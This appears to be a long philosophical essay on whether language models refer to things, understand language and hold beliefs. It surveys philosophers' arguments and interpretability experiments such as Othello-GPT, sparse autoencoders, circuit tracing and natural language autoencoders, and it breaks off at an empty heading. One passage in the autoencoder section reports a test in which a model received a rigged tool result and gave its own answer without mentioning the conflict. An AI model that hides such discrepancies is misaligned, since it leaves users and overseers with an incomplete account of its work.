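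Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, she points to children and to cases where people refer involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name's reference. Someone who mutters "Napoleon" while asleep may still have uttered the emperor's name. A real parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" would then seem to refer to him too. Pepp's supporters could accept this, because a word can refer even if the animal or machine producing it understands nothing.

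Pepp's *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* explains how both sides could be partly right. What people say gets some of its meaning from their beliefs and intentions, and some from the language they use, regardless of what they have in mind. She argues that a model's output has only the second kind of meaning, which makes it different from human speech but doesn't make its meaning an illusion.

Emma Borg's view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, is similarly that a model's sentences have the standing content that English gives to sentences of that type, because the model defers to the linguistic community. This limits what the case of Sita can show. Her intention may determine which of two English meanings "bat" has in the window example, but the word has both meanings because of the community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye show that conventions depend on people's attitudes, but it doesn't follow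 that everything that produces an English sentence must have those attitudes.

### Photocopiers, libraries and invented names

A photocopy of a book means what the book means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, but say it is because the photocopier preserves the author's text. Language models produce sentences nobody has written before, so it is harder to see where the meaning of a whole sentence could come from.

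Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how a model's words can refer to the world without assuming that models have beliefs, desires or intentions. They begin with a program that copies single words at random from a collection of human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would on a photocopy. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like one blown into sand by the wind.

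A second program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with another name from the collection. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false and perhaps new, but Lederman and Mahowald consider it meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure that made the original a meaningful sentence. They think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Models trained on text that people can understand produce such text themselves, whereas they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The new sentences therefore inherit both their structure and the meanings of their words from human text.

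Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language that has the same syntax and statistical patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. This is a fair objection to the claim that models respond to intelligibility, but it doesn't show that their outputs fail to refer. People on Twin Earth have the same beliefs as we do and say the same sentences, but their word "water" refers to something else. An externalist would expect two identical models to refer to different things if their training texts had different histories.

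Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the model drew them.

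Human intentions might enter in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to human feedback in post-training, but base models also produce text that seems meaningful. The developers may have intended the model to use language, but another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its invented names would seem no less meaningful. The user may intend the new name to refer to someone, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Finally, readers may supply the reference, but that would make it too easy to produce meaningful words. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rained, we could learn about the weather from the frogs, but they wouldn't be using an English word.

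A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be accurate, apply in many situations and be easy to use. For example, if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu reads French and holds office hours, the easiest way to predict its answers is to suppose that it believes Lu is a professor. Saying that an apple wants to fall, by contrast, doesn't improve our predictions. On this view, a model could have intentions without being conscious, and Lederman and Mahowald think the invented names are some evidence that models do have intentions.

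The description in "Marion Starlight" doesn't establish that the name refers to Robespierre, because the details quoted above also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who served with him on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him on the guillotine. If a person had written the description, we could ask who they had in mind. For the model, we would need evidence that something in its activations singled out Robespierre while it was writing. Without that evidence, the model may have produced a description that fits several people, and readers may have chosen the most famous one.

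We could also deny that such names refer but accept that most of a model's words do. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to this view, although it implies that some text that seems meaningful isn't. Pepp suggests that a system can have a particular object in mind in a more basic way, without full beliefs or intentions. This might apply to the typed picture, because the picture is part of the model's input when the model starts describing the parts.

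### Which disagreements are about models

Koch disagrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about whether anyone needs intentions to borrow a name. For the sake of argument, Koch grants that a language model has none. The same dispute arises over parrots and people who talk in their sleep. More research on language models won't settle it, because the two sides could agree about every weight and activation in a model and still disagree about whether its words refer.

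Gubelmann's main argument is also about meaning in general. He traces the grounding problem to the theory that the mind works by manipulating symbols in an inner language. Those symbols do seem to need some connection to the world. He thinks words in a public language get their meaning from social norms about how to use them correctly, so there is no further connection to explain. Others hold that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, in which case its connections to other words may be enough to give it meaning. These views have consequences for language models, but none rests on a discovery about how the models work.

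Other disagreements are about the models themselves. Researchers can test whether the vectors for "bat" separate its two senses, whether a model's answers about Lu are consistent enough to count as beliefs, and whether any internal state picks out Robespierre. The results matter most to people who think reference requires intentions and that a state can count as an intention because of what it does. They matter much less to Pepp, who thinks borrowed reference doesn't require intentions.

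### Images, tools and robots

Many current models also learn from images. A photograph of a dog records light from the dog, so a model trained on captioned photographs has a connection between the word "dog" and dogs that doesn't depend only on what people have written. This provides much of what Harnad wanted, and Bender and Koller's argument about models that learn from form alone no longer applies. A photograph doesn't show whether its caption names the animal, the breed or what the dog is doing, but a child who hears an adult say "dog" has the same problem. Both can narrow down the possibilities by comparing many examples.

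Tools can connect a model to what is happening now. If a model can read a sensor on the user's front door, its answer about whether the door is open can change when somebody shuts it. A robot can also act on its words. If it reaches for a cup that isn't there, its hand closes on nothing, and the failed grasp becomes part of its next input.

Searle would still say that cameras and sensors only add more numbers. They also don't answer the argument from missing intentions, since Sita was looking at a baseball bat in the window when she said something false about a flying mammal. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about her, showing a model the same object wouldn't determine what its word "bat" means.

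Externalists never thought a model needed a camera to refer to things. A camera can help a model refer to dogs and doors, but people use many words for things they will never see. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, so anyone who uses his name today depends on the people who used it before.

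## The case that language models do understand

Luke, the logic student, had read only one sentence about Peano, but a language model can connect Peano's name with his axioms for arithmetic and can correct Luke's mistake about Gödel. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers think that understanding a word consists mostly of making such connections, and that a model can learn them from text. Others argue from what models do in conversation and try to rely as little as possible on a theory of meaning.

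### What makes something a postage stamp

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller's octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. Many words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no referent that anyone could point to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has made one. They can also work out that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, a park with fine views of the bay. A treaty stays in force after somebody burns the paper, so "treaty" doesn't refer to the paper.

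We would accept many things as postage stamps that we have never considered before. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very big parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones. These all count as stamps, roughly, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that the post office will deliver it. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies in these connections to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps, without anyone redefining the word.

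Piantadosi and Hill take another example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them. Most people who use it have little idea what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation aren't meaningless.

Text can reveal such connections because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite mathematical results showing that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct a system that has several. For example, a list of a pendulum's positions over time also reveals its speed. These results show that intuition is a poor guide to what text leaves out, although they don't show that text contains enough information about human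 concepts.

The theory also suggests a reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have the intentions that give words meaning. Piantadosi and Hill say that if a model's internal states have conceptual roles and the model turns those states into words, its words express what the states mean. They think large models probably also do some implicit planning of what a sentence will achieve.

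One difficulty for the theory is holism. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, a stamp collector and someone who posts one card a year mean different things by "stamp". No model could then mean exactly what we mean, but no two people could mean the same thing either. Defenders usually answer that similar roles are enough. Piantadosi and Hill likewise treat meaning as a matter of degree. People's concept of water became richer when they discovered that water is H₂O, but it was not meaningless before. This is a sensible reply, although there is no agreed way to measure how similar two sets of concepts are when every concept in one differs slightly from its counterpart in the other.

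Conceptual roles also seem unable to determine when a sentence is true. The connections between our concepts let us infer that letters cost more to send if stamps cost more, but not whether stamps have gone up in price. Putnam's Twin Earth makes the problem worse, because "water" has the same connections on both planets but refers to different liquids. That counts against Piantadosi and Hill's claim that the right connections let us determine what a word refers to. They accept that reference matters for some concepts, and treat it as one optional part of a word's role. A defender of conceptual roles could instead combine the theory with externalism. A model's word "water" would then refer to H₂O because of the word's history, and the model would understand it to the extent that it had learned the right connections.

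Block requires more, because he includes in a concept's role the part it plays in perception and decisions as well as in thought. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about theories that explain meaning by inference. Someone who understands "This is a cat" can usually say it on seeing a cat and act accordingly, for example by shutting the dog in another room. A model trained only on text has no such connections to perception or action. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but they compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O. The comparison works well for "prime number" but badly for "red", because most of the role of "red" depends on seeing. Models that process images and operate tools have some of these connections.

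Piantadosi and Hill say that neither a model's design nor its training can show which meanings it has, because meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another. It would count against their case if a model wrote fluently about stamps but its internal states lacked these relations. One sign of this would be that the model failed to work out the consequences of a change. For example, if told that a country has replaced money with ration coupons, a model that understands "stamp" should infer that people there need coupons to post a letter. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill thought that success on tasks of this general kind already gave a "promising, partial affirmative" answer.

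### Whether a model takes part in the practice

Piantadosi and Hill credit Ludwig Wittgenstein with a similar argument about "water", but Wittgenstein looked for meaning in what people do together more than in connections inside one person's head. He called activities that involve words "language games". In one, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. In another example, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. The pupil may feel sure of having understood, but the answer is wrong because of how people use "add 2".

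Both sides can use these ideas. If understanding shows in how someone uses words, a model that uses "slab" as we do seems to understand it, even if we find only arithmetic inside the model. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, replies that a model is not a player in the language game. The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something means taking on a commitment. If a colleague tells us that the train leaves at nine, we can ask how they know, and if they are wrong, we can blame them and trust them less next time. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, Fenoglio says, it is people who decide whether it is correct and answer for the consequences, and the sentence counts for nothing until one of them accepts it.

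A chatbot that gives the wrong time will often apologise and correct itself when challenged. Fenoglio considers this only behaviour, and requires that the chatbot have a position in which others can sanction it and it bears the consequences. No behavioural evidence could satisfy this criterion, which Fenoglio says is deliberate, so a more capable model would be no closer to meeting it. The verdict could change only if people treated the system differently, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

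This explains well why we blame a company and not its chatbot, but it is less convincing about understanding. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's letters may understand every word without making any commitments. A Wittgensteinian can answer that this reader learned the language by taking part in other conversations. A model hasn't done that in the ordinary way, although people correct its answers during post-training, much as adults correct a toddler whom nobody yet holds responsible for anything. Fenoglio treats whether models understand as a secondary question, and people could be fully responsible for a model's sentences even if the model understood them.

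### Beliefs as the best way to make sense of something

Donald Davidson studied meaning by asking how we could interpret a complete stranger. In his example, a man called Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. An interpreter who knows no German can guess that the words mean "It is raining", but only by assuming that Kurt has noticed the rain and believes what he says. We need to know what Kurt believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

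Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. As a Lander University page summarises it, the interpreter looks for "logical consistency in the thought of the speaker" and assumes the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as we would. Davidson thought these assumptions were more than a useful method, because to have beliefs is to be interpretable in this way. A creature too incoherent for anyone to interpret would, in his view, have no beliefs. This is a form of interpretationism.

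Most of what a current model writes is easy to interpret as consistent and largely true. But Davidson might not have been persuaded that this shows understanding. He held, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, that only creatures in communication with others can think, and that they must react to the same objects as well as to each other. In an essay on Turing's test, he complained that typed answers don't show how a machine's words are connected to the world. Kurt's interpreter can see that he is in the rain when he talks about it, but an interpreter of a text-only model has only its sentences.

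Daniel Dennett set a less demanding standard. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its chips or the design of its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. Realists think that having a belief is a fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wanted to keep something of both, because he thought the patterns we find with the intentional stance are real. He imagines a Martian who has no idea of belief but can predict everything people do from physics alone. When we hear a woman on the phone tell her husband to pick up some wine if he is bringing his boss to dinner, we predict that a car will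 arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To the Martian, our success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" (passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*).

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that we would miss much of what current AI systems can do if we described only their low-level algorithms. It cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's suggestion that beliefs might help a model predict text, in which case training could favor them. Whether training has produced beliefs is then "largely an empirical matter".

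In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, the critics Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's own summary of interpretationism, which is that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". If interpretationism offers only this, it treats models and people alike by making belief less real in both.

A more direct objection is that the intentional stance works just as well on a machine that only appears to have beliefs. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Someone could predict Blockhead's replies very well by treating it as having beliefs, so an interpretationist seems forced to say that it has beliefs.

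Nobody could build Blockhead, because its table would be too large. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a table for 30 turns would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner add that language models can memorise only a limited amount and often produce text that is absent from their training data. This shows that models are not Blockheads, but it doesn't answer the objection to interpretationism, which depends only on Blockhead being possible in principle. An interpretationist can either accept that Blockhead would have beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside a system, in which case being easy to interpret is no longer enough for having beliefs.

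If attributing beliefs to models predicted nothing, that would count against interpretationism about models. For example, if small changes in wording randomly altered a model's answers about Lu, the professor of French history, no set of beliefs would make sense of those answers, and we would do better with some other description.

### From answering a question to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) begin with what they think anyone can observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and we tell it that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it acknowledges the mistake.

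Cappelen and Dever then argue that understanding and answering questions requires other mental states. On their account, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions correctly knows things and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They therefore credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires, plans and reasoning, and call it a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They leave consciousness out of the argument.

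Cappelen and Dever say that this behaviour is strong evidence of a mind, whereas interpretationists say that a mind consists in behaving this way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him of murder, and he can't dispel that suspicion by pointing out that an innocent man could be holding a knife. They think Searle's room and the octopus show only that good evidence can mislead.

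Many critics would object that "ChatGPT answered my question" is loose talk. Cappelen and Dever reply that people take back loose talk when questioned. Someone who says their fridge is angry will take it back if asked whether fridges really get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did.

This doesn't establish as much as Cappelen and Dever need. A driver who says that the satnav told them to turn left won't take it back, but few people conclude that the satnav has beliefs and goals. "Tell" and "answer" may be literally true of a machine without implying everything they imply about a person. Cappelen and Dever consider someone who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that this person can't explain why Claude keeps being right. We can explain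 why a satnav keeps being right without assuming that it knows anything, because we know about its stored map and its route-finding program. Their argument is therefore strongest if nobody can explain a language model's correct answers in a similar way.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that chatbots produce meaningful sentences, but objects that Cappelen and Dever don't explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot merely plays the part of someone who answers questions. Cappelen and Dever point out that playing a part takes more beliefs and intentions than answering does.

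Cappelen and Dever think people judge whether something has a mind with well over 99% accuracy, since we almost never mistake a tree for a speaker or a friend for an object. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a few simple rules to produce canned replies. Cappelen and Dever answer that it fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person lost patience after four of its sentences. Conversations with today's models have been far longer and have involved far more people, although Cappelen and Dever admit that the impression of a mind could still be an illusion.

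The 99% figure is a guess based on people, pets, trees and fridges. Nobody built any of these by training it on a vast record of human conversation, so our success in judging them is weak evidence that we judge language models well. Humanlike conversation is weaker evidence of understanding when we know that the speaker was trained on such a record.

Cappelen and Dever say that to defeat the argument, a critic has to name a feature that people have, show that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that models lack it. They don't accept mistakes as evidence against a model if we would forgive an eight-year-old for similar ones.

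### Belief unless something defeats it

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious view in *Deflating Deflationism*. They quote Harnad's remark that if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we wouldn't need to see them to conclude that they had a mind. It would then be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote the same letters, just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should by default attribute mental states to a system that seems to have a mind, and stop if we find good reason to. Evidence that the system gives canned responses would be such a reason. Failures on simple variants of a task, or facts about how the system was trained, might be too, although they think that critics who appeal to these have not yet made their case.

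Grzankowski and colleagues apply the default only to states that demand little of a system, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires. On an account they borrow from Jerry Fodor, a belief that it is raining is an internal state that is about the rain, can be true or false, and has the usual effects of such a belief, like making someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. They are much more cautious about conscious experience, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, which they think require a more richly integrated system. They don't place understanding in either group, so their conclusion supports the claim that a model understands what we write only if we add that understanding a sentence consists in having suitable beliefs and knowledge.

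They raise a good objection to their own view, which is that Fodor's account may be false of human belief, so it isn't obvious why a model that satisfies it should count as having beliefs. They can't simply define "belief" as Fodor does, because the claim that models have beliefs would then be trivial. They answer that the account could still describe a real but simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. The way people talk is a guide to which kinds are worth looking for, although scientists can overrule it, as biologists did when they decided that kelp is not a plant.

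Whether a model has F-beliefs then depends on what is inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that save a model's observations and plans as English sentences and later feed them back to it. These sentences can be true or false, and they influence what the agent does. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that it is hard to deny that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense. It adds that some philosophers may disagree, because they think a belief must work inside a system much as it does inside a person.

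A simpler doubt is that a sentence saved in the agent's notes, such as "The shop closes at five", is true or false because of what it means in English, as it would be on a shopping list. If a belief must be about something without getting its meaning from a public language, the notes are not enough, and we have to look for beliefs in the activations of the model that reads them.

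## Whether states inside the network represent anything

Before looking for beliefs in a model's activations, researchers need a way to tell whether an activation represents anything. They can test two of the three conditions: that the activation carries information about something, and that the network uses it for that reason. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. (The remaining condition, that it can be wrong, raises separate problems.)

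### Probes and interventions

English speakers write "the keys to the cabinet are" but "the key to the cabinets is". To predict the verb correctly, a network needs information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and it can't just use the nearest noun. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a small separate program that uses the network's activations to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. A linear probe computes a single score, w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples.

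Suppose the vector after "The keys to the cabinet" has two entries, (0.9, 0.2), and the probe's learned parameters are w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, above zero, so the probe outputs "plural". If the vector after "The key to the cabinets" is (0.1, 0.4), the score is −0.7, so the probe outputs "singular".

A successful probe proves little by itself. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A flexible probe can also learn much of the task itself, rather than find the answer in the network's states. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words arbitrary labels, and a flexible probe learned them nearly as well as it learned parts of speech.

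An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In the invented example, a researcher could subtract 0.36 × w from the vector for "The keys to the cabinet". This gives (0.18, 0.56), which has a score of −0.7. The network then finishes its calculation from the altered vector. If "is" now gets a higher probability than "are", the network uses this direction to choose the verb. If the probabilities don't change, the probe has probably found information that the network doesn't use.

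Yair Lakretz and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2019 on an LSTM, an earlier kind of language model. Out of 1,300 units, they found two that carried the subject's number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. When the researchers switched off one of these units, the network made more mistakes on sentences where another noun came between the subject and the verb. The units therefore meet both conditions, although they represent a fact about the sentence, not about keys.

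Interventions can mislead too. The false "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B let researchers change the model's answers by ten, even though the model could add almost as well without it. The evidence is stronger if changing a state changes the output as predicted and removing the state also damages the ability.

### A network that never saw the board

The best-known experiment on representation used the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". It never received the rules or a picture of the board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

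After the network had trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another network without the quarter of possible games that open with C5. That network still predicted legal moves in those games almost perfectly.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the activations. Linear probes got about 20% of the squares wrong. More flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about a quarter when applied to an untrained network. A sceptic could still suspect that the flexible probes were working out the board themselves. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues weakened this suspicion. They trained linear probes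 to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and the probes read the board almost perfectly. A linear probe for "black" fails because the players take turns, so the direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next.

Li and colleagues altered the network's activations so that the contents of one square appeared to change, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when the activations were left alone. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. The network can't have memorized games that led to those boards, so this is strong evidence that it was using its record of the squares.

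Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in an arrangement that looks like the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of the same pattern in a control that used random data, and nobody has shown that the network uses the arrangement.

### One board, many local rules

The experiments show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but not how. In 2024 a group led by a researcher who writes as jylin04 looked for the method and found many local rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe one rule that updates particular squares when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge.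 Nanda and colleagues also found that in the last few moves of the game the network seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

A person who knows Othello can state one rule for which discs to flip, and nobody has found an equivalent single rule in the network. The local rules don't undermine the evidence from the interventions, just as a shopkeeper's accurate list still represents the stock even if dozens of separate habits go into keeping it.

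Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who did the Manhattan experiment, tested whether such a network's predictions are consistent. If two different lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should predict the same legal moves next. In their 2024 paper, a network trained on randomly generated Othello games did well on tests like this, while one trained on championship games did badly, although it usually predicted legal moves. In the Manhattan experiment, closing 1% of the streets reduced the accuracy of the model's directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

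In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets very precisely. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula they found was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it differed between sets of solar systems. In a similar test with the game Othello, networks learned to output the board, but they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one.

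This finding is compatible with the probes that read the board almost perfectly, because the experiments measure different things. A probe tests whether the information is present in the network, while Vafa and colleagues' later test shows what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. Together, the results suggest that a network can represent every square of a board and still be organised mainly around which moves are legal.

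### Circuits in deployed models

When a model is trained on a board game with only 64 squares, researchers know in advance what to look for. They usually don't for the models that people use every day, so they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and try to work out what each one stands for by finding the inputs that activate it most. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in photographs.

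Beckmann and Queloz report that when the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". So the feature affects the output, but the experiment shows little about what the feature does at normal strength. Sparse autoencoders can also find features that seem interpretable in networks with random weights, which is another reason for caution.

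In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how features affect one another in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while separate features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" instead of a word for "large" in each language. This is hard to explain if the model learns only which words follow one another, since the three prompts have no words in common.

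The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the question didn't mention Texas. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore carry information about the state, and later steps use that information to find the capital.

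Another experiment gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the second line ended in "habit" instead. A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare a word several tokens ahead.

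These studies cover selected cases. The researchers traced features in a simplified copy of the model, which doesn't always calculate the same way as the original. They said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more direct way to read activations. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn those paragraphs back into the activation. Training reduces

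‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the expression is the squared distance between them. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another model had written. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

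The descriptions also contain many false statements. When the input was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the input never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several consecutive tokens.

A bigger worry is that the verbalizer is a capable language model. If an activation contains traces of "carrot" and "grab it", the verbalizer might guess that a rabbit comes next even if the original model has planned nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the carrot couplet, using Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. This worked about half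 the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit changed the word the model was going to use without giving it another workable plan.

Other methods can confirm what the descriptions suggest. In one test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool. When the researchers traced the model's features, they found one for "ends with 91" that was active while it was still reading the problem.

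*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper from 2026, uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to rank the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, without needing a second language model to write descriptions. Researchers calculate how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would change the activations in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. They then multiply an activation by J and put the result through the network's usual final step to get the ranked list of words.

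When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted to five, but the lens also found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down. This is evidence that the model uses these states. The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to express, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

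### Three kinds of connection

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this by responding to the name, descriptions and photographs of the bridge.

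*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them. The second part of each layer transforms each token's vector separately, and its weights can add a "San Francisco" direction whenever the bridge feature is active. These weights stay fixed after training, but Othello-GPT shows that a network can also update its record of a situation while it processes the input.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Their main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, except that this clock had 113 hours. On such a clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. The network started by memorising its training examples but later developed a general method. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles with formulas such as

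cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

An angle wraps around after a full turn, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. It calculates at several frequencies and combines the results, because a single frequency would also give high scores to neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14.

Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding, which seems too generous. The frequencies in the weights fit a 113-hour clock, so the network can't add hours on a 12-hour clock. Someone who understood the principle could switch easily. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing "crystallized" understanding, which a network acquires in training, from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle when a problem requires it.

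They also warn that sophisticated mechanisms don't replace crude ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism that estimates the total at about 92 and others that work out its final digits, which together give 95. When the same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "sport" by raising the probability of every sport, while another links Jordan to basketball. Some models also contain a circuit for valid logical arguments, but other mechanisms can override it. These models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an argument with a believable conclusion, although both are valid if there are any apples.

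### Looking for beliefs

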